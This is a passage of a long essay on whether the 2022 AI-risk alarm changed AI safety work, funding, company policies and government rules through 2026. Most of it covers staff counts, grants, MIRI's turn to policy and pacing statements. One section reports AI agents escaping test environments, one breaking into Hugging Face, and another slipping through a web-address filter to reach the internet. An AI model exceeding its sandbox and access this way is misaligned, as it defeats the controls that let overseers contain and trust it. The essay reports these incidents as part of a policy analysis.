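Staff numbers probably grew less than fivefold. The 2025 count covers 489 staff at 45 non-technical organisations, and 294 of them work at organisations that existed by the end of 2022. Either those older organisations nearly tripled in size or the earlier estimate missed some of their staff. If they hadn't grown at all, total staff would have risen by only about two thirds. The true increase is probably between that and fivefold.

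The 2025 figures are rough too. They include 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but someone who works there guessed that only about a quarter of them study the risks of transformative AI. The figures also leave out some sizeable organisations, including the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). LawAI grew from 20 to 28 staff in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

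A large part of the growth came from governments. Organisations founded since the start of 2023 account for 195 of the 489 people, and 85 of those work for official bodies in Britain, the United States and the European Union. Governments created these 85 jobs, though people from the AI safety community filled some of them.

The founding dates say more about the effect of 2022. I count the organisations in each list by the year they began:

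| Year founded | Technical | Non-technical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 3 | 2 |
| 2021 | 9 | 2 |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 |
| 2023 | 10 | 7 |
| 2024 | 15 | 11 |

The technical column includes several university research groups, and three organisations (the Center for AI Safety, Epoch AI and Britain's AI Security Institute) are in both columns. The figures leave out most groups that have closed, including the Center for AI Policy, so they somewhat understate the earlier years.

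In 2022, when the alarm was new and money was plentiful, people founded many more technical organisations than governance ones. New governance organisations became common only after ChatGPT's release. This suggests that people first responded to the alarm with more alignment research, and that political demand did more than short timelines to expand governance work. But organisations take time to start, and the collapse of FTX caused further delays, so some of the groups founded in 2023, including Larsen's, were delayed results of the 2022 alarm.

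Training programmes grew over the same period. GovAI's three-month fellowship started with a cohort of four and took 12 people in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 37 in 2024. Lennart Heim joined as a fellow with little experience. His work on computing power influenced policy in Britain and the United States, and about two years after joining he left to lead a team at RAND. Other fellows went to the UK AI Safety Institute, to think tanks and to AI companies.

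The number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025. Some of them were probably already doing similar work under another label.

Fellowship applications rose much later than the alarm. The Institute for Law & AI received 9.5 times as many in 2025 as in 2024. Also in 2025, more than 5,600 people applied for 29 fellowship places at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, or about 190 per place, according to IAPS's *2025 Year in Review* (2025). Applying takes little effort, so most of these people may never work in the field. But the programmes now lack places and supervisors more than interested applicants. In 2024, GovAI already expected to need outside supervisors to train larger groups.

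## Whether people and organisations changed what they did

It is easy to say that AI is an emergency without acting differently. A person or organisation changes strategy by pursuing a different goal, spending time or money differently, or accepting a drawback they used to avoid. If only their language changes, that is a change of rhetoric, as when a researcher starts telling friends that AGI is five years away but carries on with the same project for the same employer.

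When someone's job is persuasion, it is harder to tell whether they changed what they did or only what they said. An organisation that hires a communications team to produce alarming articles has changed its strategy, but an alignment researcher who writes one over a weekend has not. People can also be sincerely alarmed and change nothing, because they were already acting on the danger before 2022.

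### MIRI's new mission

MIRI clearly changed what it did. It had spent most of its existence working on alignment, but in its 2024 strategy update it expected to prioritise policy and communications over research. Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, wrote that MIRI wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans until people understood it far better. He wrote that governments not ready for that could at least build an "off switch", the laws and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or halt the whole field later.

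MIRI's staff changed along with its goal. Harlan Stewart, who had just joined the communications team, reported that Soares had moved from chief executive to president and that MIRI had hired a senior communications manager. MIRI was also starting a team to work on the technical side of regulation, with two people at first and plans for five to eight by the end of the year.

MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023 and expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024, so it was funding different work with about the same money. It also took a financial risk, because it hadn't run a fundraiser since 2019 and didn't know whether the donors who had paid for alignment research would pay for advocacy. Its reserves of $16 million, enough for about two years, made that risk easier to take.

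Some people thought the change was a mistake. One member of MIRI's staff argued that research was still what the organisation did best, and expected that over the next one to three years persuading the companies' decision makers would achieve more than regulation. One reader of the update predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from doing technical research.

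Bourgon said MIRI adopted the new strategy because it had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and had gained some hope of persuading the public and governments. The loss of hope goes back at least to late 2020, when MIRI began to scale back its alignment research, well before the alarm of 2022. The new hope came almost entirely from events in 2023.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some people at MIRI more than they had expected, but the public reaction surprised MIRI more. Yudkowsky's article in TIME, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and prompted questions at a White House press briefing. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In December 2023, Bourgon attended a Senate forum that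 Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking everyone for their P(doom). MIRI wouldn't have predicted any of this interest at the start of the year.

MIRI's old plan had failed by the end of 2020 and its new one began in 2023, so the alarm of 2022 fell between them. In the meantime, MIRI looked for a better plan, wrote up its views and supported research on a smaller scale. Its spending was at its lowest in 2022. Judged by what MIRI did, Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" announcement was mostly a change of rhetoric, because he was telling people how to work with very little hope when MIRI hadn't yet found anything new to work on.

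MIRI had also changed course before. It began in 2000 by trying to speed up AI and turned to alignment around 2003. It focused on building a community from about 2006, on mathematical theory from 2013, and on more engineering-heavy research from 2017. Because it had changed its main approach every three to seven years, it might well have done so again by 2023 without any alarm, although nothing in that history suggests it would have chosen politics.

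Shorter timelines played a fairly small part. MIRI says its timelines were already short, and GPT-4 made some of its staff more pessimistic. In an autumn 2023 poll, the median MIRI researcher expected AGI in nine years. There is no earlier poll to compare this with.

### Hendrycks and Habryka

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, changed how he spent his time before ChatGPT was released. In 2023 he recalled that he had cut his technical work substantially during 2022 to make time for outreach and introductory documents. He had expected public interest to surge, for two reasons. He thought Google would start to see AI as a threat to its search engine once language models did well enough on MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, and this seemed likely to happen in 2023. He had also been at a rich person's party where some well-connected guests were becoming much more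 anxious about AI.

He gave up research time, so this is a change of strategy, and it led to his organisation collecting the signatures for the statement on extinction. He also held back a finished paper for months so that it would come out with GPT-4. But he told this story after his prediction had come true, and people tend to remember their good predictions. He was also forecasting public attention rather than AGI or doom, so his reasons aren't the ones a reader would expect from a history of the 2022 alarm.

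In his review of Grace's essay, Habryka wrote that around the time it was published there was a "pretty large shift" in the strategies that he and many others pursued, and that slowing AI became a much more common goal. He found the essay's own influence hard to judge, but his best guess was that it was very influential. He didn't say how many people changed their strategies, or how much time or money they redirected.

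His complaint that people pursued the new goal on a more rhetorical basis was about the arguments they used, such as lost jobs and copyright. Somebody who will use any argument that works probably does want the goal. The complaint is therefore a reason to doubt how carefully people had thought about slowing AI, but not to doubt that they were trying to slow it.

Habryka had read a draft of the essay months before it came out, and was at first very hesitant about the idea. Grace had also been arguing with people in person for much of 2022, so her arguments were going around before ChatGPT, at least among people she knew. She noticed that these conversations had "coincided" with people moving toward her views, but nobody recorded who changed their mind after which conversation.

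If a large part of the AI safety community had changed strategy in 2022, it should have had plans ready when the public became interested in the spring of 2023. A LessWrong user complained that year that it had almost none. Hendrycks replied with a list of his own projects. Another person had been running a volunteer team for two and a half years to build an introductory website, but still thought the movement as a whole had "dropped the ball pretty hard on basic prep".

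Others rejected the complaint. One reader pointed out that most major Western newspapers had published sympathetic articles, that leading researchers had signed public warnings and that the British government was paying for safety work. The reader attributed this progress to twenty years of groundwork. This is a reasonable defence of the community, but it gives the events of 2022 even less credit, because nearly all of that groundwork came before them.

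### People who kept to their plans

Rohin Shah had expected for at least a couple of years that alignment would become mainstream and that the quality of debate would then fall. He didn't think he could do much to improve the public debate. He preferred to talk to individuals and small groups, and to advise people who made important decisions, which was a major reason he chose to work at an AI company. He kept to this approach after ChatGPT. His one regret was that alignment became mainstream so suddenly. He had assumed that the community could ask for a little more each year as more people became convinced, and he would have wanted it to have some very large requests ready.

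Safety teams at the companies also mostly carried on as before. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture together contributed about $32 million a year to AI safety (range $19 million to $54 million). The figure is based on a guess at each team's size, multiplied by twice the typical salary. The companies' new funding after ChatGPT also went to technical work. In October 2023 an industry group announced a $10 million fund, mainly for ways of testing models and finding their flaws, and in December OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside alignment research.

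Across the field, governance work grew faster than alignment work, but both grew. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the share of full-time staff in non-technical work rose from 25% in 2022 to 45% in 2025, while the number of technical staff doubled. Larsen and colleagues had wanted people to switch from alignment to governance, but these totals suggest that most of the governance staff were additional people. The totals don't show how many individuals switched, since newcomers could have replaced alignment researchers who left.

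Some people in governance had no need to change either. Jason Matheny co-chaired the task force behind a national AI plan for the American government in 2016, founded a research centre on technology and security in 2018, and later became head of RAND. In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, argued that most concrete progress against the worst risks came from dozens of people working mostly out of sight for years. His examples include the network of government AI safety institutes, AI companies' safety policies and export controls on chips. He thought public argument might be necessary but was a small part of the work.

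Muehlhauser helped fund a lot of that quiet work, so he has a reason to value it. Still, his examples suggest that the alarm did not cause everything that happened after it. An official who had spent five years preparing for a moment of political interest would have looked busy in 2023 without having changed their strategy.

### What the grant records show

A grant-maker's records should be better evidence than people's memories. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, from October 2024, has a table of technical AI safety grants made by Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field. The table sorts the grants by subject but leaves out those for evaluations, which are tests of what models can do.

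| Year | Technical grants other than evaluations | Change since 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | $62.1 million | |
| 2023 | $43.4 million | −30% |
| 2024 (projected) | $10.8 million | −83% |

By the time of the analysis, Open Philanthropy had made $28 million in technical grants in 2024, 68% of it for evaluations. If grants continued at the same pace, the total for the year would be about $34 million, at least 45% less than in 2022. So the largest funder seems to have cut its support for alignment research sharply in the two years after the alarm, and to have spent most of what was left on evaluations.

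The analysis doesn't report totals for policy grants, so it doesn't show whether the money went to governance. There are individual examples, though one gift can't establish a trend. On the advice of its AI governance team, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $6 million for Matheny to spend as he chose, and he used it for RAND's centre on technology and security policy. That gift alone is more than half of the projected 2024 figure in the table.

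The yearly figures are also rough. The analyst classified most grants by their names alone. Open Philanthropy often pays for several years at once, as it did in 2021 with an $11 million grant to a Berkeley research centre, so its total may fall the next year without any change of policy. Its average AI safety grant is $1.67 million but the median is only about $257,000, so a few very large grants determine each year's total. Most of the 2024 money for evaluations came from a single call for proposals on benchmarks.

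The longer trend isn't much steadier. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, written before most of these events, found that the annual total had been growing by about $9 million a year, but a straight line explained only 40% of the variation. The totals are so uneven that a difference between one year and the next is weak evidence of a change in strategy.

Data from other funders doesn't show the alarm's effect any more clearly. In 2023, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by Jaan Tallinn, gave about $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave about $4.3 million. The $46 million is hard to reconcile with the $43.4 million in the table, because the difference would leave less than $3 million for all of Open Philanthropy's evaluation and policy grants. The two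 analyses must be counting different things.

The overview also cites earlier estimates of about $9 million for the whole field in 2017 and about $40 million from effective altruists in 2019. By these estimates, spending more than quadrupled from 2017 to 2019 and roughly doubled from 2019 to 2023. The methods differ, but if funding boomed, it did so before 2022. The FTX Future Fund added about $32 million between February and August 2022 and then disappeared, which must have partly hidden what other donors were doing.

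Open Philanthropy may have had other reasons for changing its grants. In *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a podcast interview, Habryka said that its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. According to Habryka, projects then had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because the staff had too little contact with his foundation to argue for exceptions. The hosts acknowledged the interview was one-sided, and Habryka's own organisation depends on donations. But if he is right, some of the change after 2022 came from concern about Moskovitz's reputation rather than from views about AI.

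### Whether Open Philanthropy acted on its long timelines

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) accused Open Philanthropy of funding the wrong things for years because it expected AGI too late and put the chance of ruin too low. He wrote that effective altruists at Oxford held the same mistaken beliefs. His main examples were Cotra's 2020 median forecast, which put AGI about thirty years away, and a report by Carlsmith that put the risk at about 5%. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that MIRI should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly those views.

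He set a test much like the one used here. He wanted evidence that people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of the chance of doom had controlled substantial grants before ChatGPT, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. He would not be impressed that staff had been free to disagree or that dissenters were still invited to parties.

Several insiders and grantees replied to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* on LessWrong. They mostly accepted his description of the beliefs but disputed the effect on grants. One former grantee agreed that if Open Philanthropy had a single view in 2020, it was a median timeline of about thirty years and about a 10% chance of ruin. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a safety group that Open Philanthropy has funded, thought that most of its AI safety money had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher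 risks than those. Many staff believed they could make more difference if AGI came soon, so they concentrated on that case. As evidence, he cited Karnofsky's 2016 statement that a chance of more than 10% by 2036 was important to how highly Karnofsky ranked the cause.

A large change in a forecast can justify a proportionally smaller change in what a funder does. Suppose a funder gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving by 2036, which was Cotra's figure in 2020, and thinks a grant does five times as much good if AGI comes by then as it does if AGI comes later (the factor of five is invented). The early case then contributes 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 to the grant's expected value and the late case contributes 0.85, so the funder should give the early case 47% of its attention, even though the median forecast is thirty years away. When Cotra raised the chance to 35% in 2022, the early case's share would have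 risen to 73%. That is an increase of a little over half, while the forecast probability more than doubled.

Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, said he had spent significant time on what the organisation should do if AGI were ten, five or three years away. In 2021 he gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2060. By the time of the dispute, he gave it more than a 50% chance by about 2031. He still thought Open Philanthropy's decisions had been better than his predictions. Many of the people who expected AGI soonest had wanted him to fund alignment research more aggressively and put less effort into policy, and he thought following their advice would often have made things worse.

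If Karnofsky remembers correctly, short timelines led people toward alignment research rather than governance before 2022. That fits the large number of technical organisations founded in 2022.

Yudkowsky replied that a funder who says AI is probably far away, but offers money for some papers just in case, will get papers that do more harm than good. He also complained that when Open Philanthropy ran a contest for essays that might change its mind about AI, all the prize money went to arguments for longer timelines and lower risk.

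Shlegeris and Karnofsky are more convincing on whether Open Philanthropy planned for early AGI, because the 2016 statement was public long before anyone had a reason to defend it. They are less convincing on the question Yudkowsky asked, because taking early AGI seriously as a possibility is different from giving control of the money to somebody who expects it. The best evidence would be a list of grants with the timeline each one assumed, but nobody produced such a list. However, a funder that had already planned for the forecasts that alarmed everyone else would have had less to change in 2022, so a steady pattern of grants wouldn't show that it was ignoring them.

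### ChatGPT and the other possible causes

ChatGPT came out three weeks before Grace's essay, and GPT-4 came out less than three months after it. People who changed what they did in 2023 could have been responding to the arguments, the products or the public's reaction to the products, and many of them probably couldn't say which.

ChatGPT can't have prompted lc, Hendrycks, or Larsen and colleagues, who had all acted before its release on 30 November 2022. But these were individuals and small groups. The larger and more expensive changes, including MIRI's new mission and most of the new governance organisations, came after the release, and the people responsible often mentioned the new political interest. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff likewise write that the movement went from niche to mainstream after generative AI became popular. They also partly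 credit its members' presence in leading AI companies and policy discussions, which had taken years to build.

An event that comes first isn't always the cause. Hendrycks changed his work before the public reaction to ChatGPT because he expected something like it. Some changes, such as Larsen's move to Congress, also had more than one cause.

Governance work might have grown without any special cause. The graphs in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* show non-technical organisations growing faster from about 2023, but a straight line also fits the data well from 2010 to 2025. If the straight line is right, the field would have been larger by 2025 even without the events of 2022. There are too few years of data after 2022 to tell which pattern is right.

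### Earlier forecasts that did not lead to a campaign

In August 2020, the median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was 2032. The same forecast caused alarm in April 2022, but in 2020 it didn't lead to a comparable movement to slow AI. An early date alone therefore isn't enough to make people change strategy.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. A date of 2032 was about twelve years away in 2020 and a little under ten in April 2022, and by December 2022 the median forecast was less than five years away. People also react to change, so a forecast that has just moved fifteen years earlier may frighten someone who had got used to the same date two years before. In 2020 the pandemic took up most people's attention, as one LessWrong commenter recalled when asked why nobody had prepared. MIRI didn't announce the failure of its main research programme until December 2020, so before then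 fewer people had reason to think that alignment research would come too late.

The philosopher William MacAskill, replying to Yudkowsky, recalled an even earlier scare in 2017, when a couple of leading safety researchers began arguing for five-year timelines soon after DeepMind's success at Go. That year Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, asked well-known staff at the Future of Humanity Institute to draw their probabilities for AGI by date. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle value, 2034, was earlier than even Cotra's shortened median in 2022.

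Ord used these numbers to show that people at Oxford had not all expected AGI to be far away. They also show that a group could expect AGI within seventeen years and still not campaign to slow it down. Eight people at one institute are a very small sample, and some of them may have acted on their forecasts in private. A LessWrong commenter described a confidential talk in 2018 at which people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but wouldn't say so openly, because they feared others would conclude that AI was important without concluding that it was dangerous. By 2022 the companies were already racing in public, so there was much less reason to keep quiet.

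### When the forecasts moved again

Forecasts moved in both directions in 2025 and 2026, so they should be a better test than a single fall. Eli Lifland's median for AGI was 2031 in April 2025. It moved to 2033 in July, after he and his colleagues corrected their model, and to 2035 in November. A year later, the whole forecasting team expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. That isn't quite the same milestone as AGI, but the forecast is far more urgent.

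There is little sign that the campaign to slow AI eased off in late 2025, though it should have if strategies closely followed forecasts. The Future of Life Institute published its statement against superintelligence that October, and fellowships in AI governance received record numbers of applications that year. MIRI's case for an international halt did not depend on whether AGI was six or ten years away, because MIRI thought alignment research would need much longer than either.

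Even people who followed the forecasts had only a weak reason to relax. In the simple model of alignment research used earlier, with its invented 5% rate of progress, an added year is worth 3.6 percentage points if AGI is six years away and 3.0 points if it is ten years away. Organisations also can't rehire their staff every time a forecast changes. Timelines were longer for only a few months, which may have been too short to affect plans that take years to carry out.

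Calls for action grew louder in 2026 as forecasts shortened, as in the July statement on pacing and the state lawmakers' letter in September. But as in 2022 and 2023, the effect of the forecasts is hard to separate from that of the new models, which both shortened the forecasts and frightened people directly. Signing a statement is also closer to rhetoric than to strategy, except for employees who risked their standing at work by signing.

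## Whether companies and governments slowed anything

Lobbying can change when AI arrives only if it affects what AI companies do. Someone who gives up alignment research to lobby has changed strategy, even if AI arrives no later. A campaign can also make slowing AI respectable to discuss, or win new rules, without delaying anything.

There is plenty of evidence that the idea of slowing AI became respectable after 2022 and that companies and governments adopted rules. There is much less evidence that AI was delayed. Companies stopped some work in 2026, but nobody can observe when AI would have arrived otherwise.

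| Step | Main result | Evidence of delay | Link to the arguments of 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Discussion | None | Loose |
| Company danger levels, from September 2023 | Rules that companies can rewrite | None before August 2026 | Close |
| US executive order, October 2023 | Reporting rules, revoked in 2025 | None | Weak |
| UK AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Testing, with no power to block a model | None | Through some of its staff |
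| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Discussion, then a veto | None | Close |
| US access framework, June 2026 | Government influence over releases | A few weeks for some releases | None known |
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September 2026 | Stricter company rules | Two weeks and 11 days, at one company | Indirect |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Discussion | None | None known |
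| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | A new company rule | At least six weeks, at one company | Indirect |
| Plan A, 2026 | Discussion | None | Direct |

### The pause letter

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter proposed that developers spend the time writing shared safety rules, and that governments impose a moratorium if the companies wouldn't stop. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI.

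No leading company announced a pause. In May Google was training Gemini, which it later presented as better than GPT-4, and in July Musk announced his own AI company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in April that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. He had criticised the letter, though, and didn't give it as the reason.

The letter cites 2022 papers on AI risk by Carlsmith and Hendrycks, but not Grace's essay. The letter's main complaint was about a race that had worsened in the previous few months, so the new products probably did more to prompt it than the arguments of 2022.

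### Promises to stop at a set level of danger

In September 2023 Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy", an idea it had developed with METR. Such a policy lists levels of dangerous capability and the protections a company must have at each one. The company can carry on unless tests find a dangerous capability before the protections are ready, in which case it should stop. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published their own policies. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set themselves.

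These policies are close to what Larsen and colleagues hoped for in November 2022. Beth Barnes had started METR's testing work before they wrote, so they didn't prompt it, but it followed the same reasoning.

The LessWrong retrospective *Have we already lost?* (April 2026) describes how the policies fitted into a larger plan, as the post's author understood it in 2024. Conditional promises would give developers time to build AI systems that could make research perhaps two or three times as productive, and to keep those systems under control. The systems would then help solve the remaining technical and political problems. People put the least effort into this last part, and many hoped to improvise it. The plan's supporters assumed that an immediate halt was politically impossible, but that companies might accept a pause once the danger was clear.

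According to *Have we already lost?*, most of the policies that followed Anthropic's were much less strict, and Anthropic had substantially loosened its own. xAI, Musk's company, had plausibly already broken its policy. The author had helped write the original proposal for these policies, but by 2026 no longer expected companies to keep promises that each made alone. The race models suggest why such promises are hard to keep.

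The overall trend showed no sign of delay either. METR reported in March 2025 that the length of the tasks AI systems could complete was growing exponentially, and over the next year the trend held or accelerated. Progress might have been faster without the promises, but nobody has shown that.

### Government rules from 2023 to 2025

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about any training run that used more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. The order gave officials no new power to stop a dangerous run. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

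Biden's order used computing power as a threshold, an idea that owes something to AI governance researchers such as Lennart Heim. But the order also dealt with fraud, discrimination and privacy, and Biden did not present it as a way to slow AI.

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute the following month. GovAI had lent staff to the department that set up the institute. The institute tests advanced models, sometimes before their release, but it can't forbid a company to train or release anything, so any delay depends on whether the company is willing to wait for the results.

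California came closer to a law with real consequences. SB 1047, introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan and keep the ability to shut the models down, and the state could have sued them if they broke the rules and a disaster followed. The legislature passed the bill in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, arguing that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were.

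One of this bill's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Hendrycks, had cut back his technical work in 2022 to make time for outreach. The bill's supporters didn't call it a way to slow AI, and predictions that it would slow innovation came mainly from opponents, including OpenAI.

Newsom did sign a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act also places duties on the developers of the largest models. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to comply with the Act, and kept its older Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond what the law requires. These laws have made companies document more of what they do, but it is hard to point to a training run that started later because of them.

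### Slowing becomes company policy

In the spring of 2022, lc found the idea of slowing AI almost taboo on LessWrong, but by 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies were proposing it.

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of those companies eventually signed, warned that society might need "the option to buy time". Larsen and colleagues had used nearly the same words in 2022. The similar wording only suggests a connection, since "buying time" is a common phrase, but the reasoning is also similar. The signers expected AI to start automating AI research, and thought that competition would keep any one company or country from slowing down alone. Fortune listed Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signers.

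In September Pachocki went further, according to *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026). He believed that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace" until companies agreed on shared safety standards. The next month, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* listed pacing as one of the company's three aims for government policy, but OpenAI had no concrete proposals for it ready yet.

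On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they give human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved.

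Altman and Brockman suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where to put the first limit, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Without those details, the proposal shows that slowing AI has become respectable, but not that OpenAI has accepted a particular restraint.

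### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI had already stopped some of its work by then. In the summer of 2026 its agents escaped from their test environments at least three times in three weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. One escape led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had lowered the models' safeguards to measure how well they could hack, but hadn't told them to attack Hugging Face. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached "Critical", the highest danger level for hacking in its policy.

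OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the newest models the company intended to release. During the pause, OpenAI strengthened its research environments and tried to break into them. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. The company wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays".

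Part of the burden is ongoing because the new monitoring system needs extra computing power, equal to about 20% of that used for the inference (running models) it monitors. If OpenAI's total computing power is fixed, the company can do about a sixth less of the monitored work than before.

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web without access to the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that it found a gap in the filter on web addresses, reached the public internet and used a public chatbot. In arguing that the run was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't get online. The company stopped the run, then decided to stop all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models until it had closed the gap and tested the system again.

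That pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The most advanced training now runs with no live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Three days before the pause ended, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run.

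The pauses resemble the first half of Larsen's 2022 story, in which an OpenAI employee halts a dangerous training run. In the second half, a competitor stops too, but in reality that did not happen at first. When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

OpenAI attributed both pauses to security failures and Astra's hacking ability, not to AGI forecasts or essays. The August pause is indirectly linked to 2022 because a danger level in a company policy helped trigger it, as the people who designed such policies had hoped. The September pause followed an accident, and a careful company might have reacted the same way without any movement to slow AI.

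### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's position changed within a month. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the delay.

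This is the best evidence so far of a company giving up time as a precaution. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That closeness also limits what one company can achieve by waiting. Suppose Anthropic would have reached a dangerous capability one month before anybody else. If it waits six weeks, a competitor gets there first and the capability arrives only a month later. If the competitor was already ahead, Anthropic's delay doesn't affect the date.

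A delay would help more if all the leading companies shared it. In the simple model of alignment research used earlier, which assumes an invented 5% rate of progress, six extra weeks raise the chance of solving alignment by about 0.5 percentage points if AGI is a year away. If research in those weeks is five times as productive as usual, the gain is about 2.7 points.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. After training a model that advances the field, it will wait 14 days before using that model to improve the capabilities of future models. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

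The delay from waiting to use a new model depends on how much the model speeds up research. If it makes research 20% faster than the previous one, 14 days without it sets the company back a little over two days, and 90 days sets it back 15. If it doubles the speed, the delays are 7 and 45 days. The rule therefore barely slows progress while AI helps only moderately, but slows it substantially if each model greatly speeds up work on the next.

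Amodei still rejects a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls it "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Yudkowsky would probably consider a six-week delay far too short. It is closer to the modest delays that Grace thought worth considering, but Amodei's explanation doesn't mention her or the other arguments of 2022.

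### What governments did in 2026

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary arrangement that would give the American government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order said explicitly that it did not create a licensing system. But the government also delayed new models that summer. It held up Anthropic's for nearly three weeks through export controls, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 by asking the company to wait. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

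The Center for AI Policy had wanted the government to have roughly this power over releases, but the administration that gained the power had been openly hostile to AI safety advocates, so it is hard to credit the advocates for it. Delaying a release also does little to slow development inside the company.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain warning traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) objects that existing systems have those traits. The bill has not become law. It resembles the halt that MIRI has recommended since 2024, but its sponsors are not known to have drawn on the essays of 2022.

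The origins of Plan A, the proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, are much clearer, since Larsen led the writing and Scott Alexander contributed some of the text. In *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes it as a minimum standard for other proposals. He wants people to ask whether politicians who propose banning data centres, or weakening safety rules to compete with China, have a vision of where it all ends, and whether that vision is at least as good as Plan A. The AI Futures Project spent most of a year on the plan, which answers in detail Alexander's old complaint that calls for a slowdown lacked specifics. No government has adopted it so far.

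### Could the strategy have worked?

In his 2025 essay *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, the writer Ben Landau-Taylor complained that advocates of slowing AI never explain why slower progress would lead to more care or wiser decisions. He made an exception for Yudkowsky, who wants to wait until people have found ways to make humans more intelligent. Landau-Taylor also predicted that a government convinced of AI's importance would develop it for military purposes, as the United States had done with other powerful technologies for a century, rather than regulate it to a halt.

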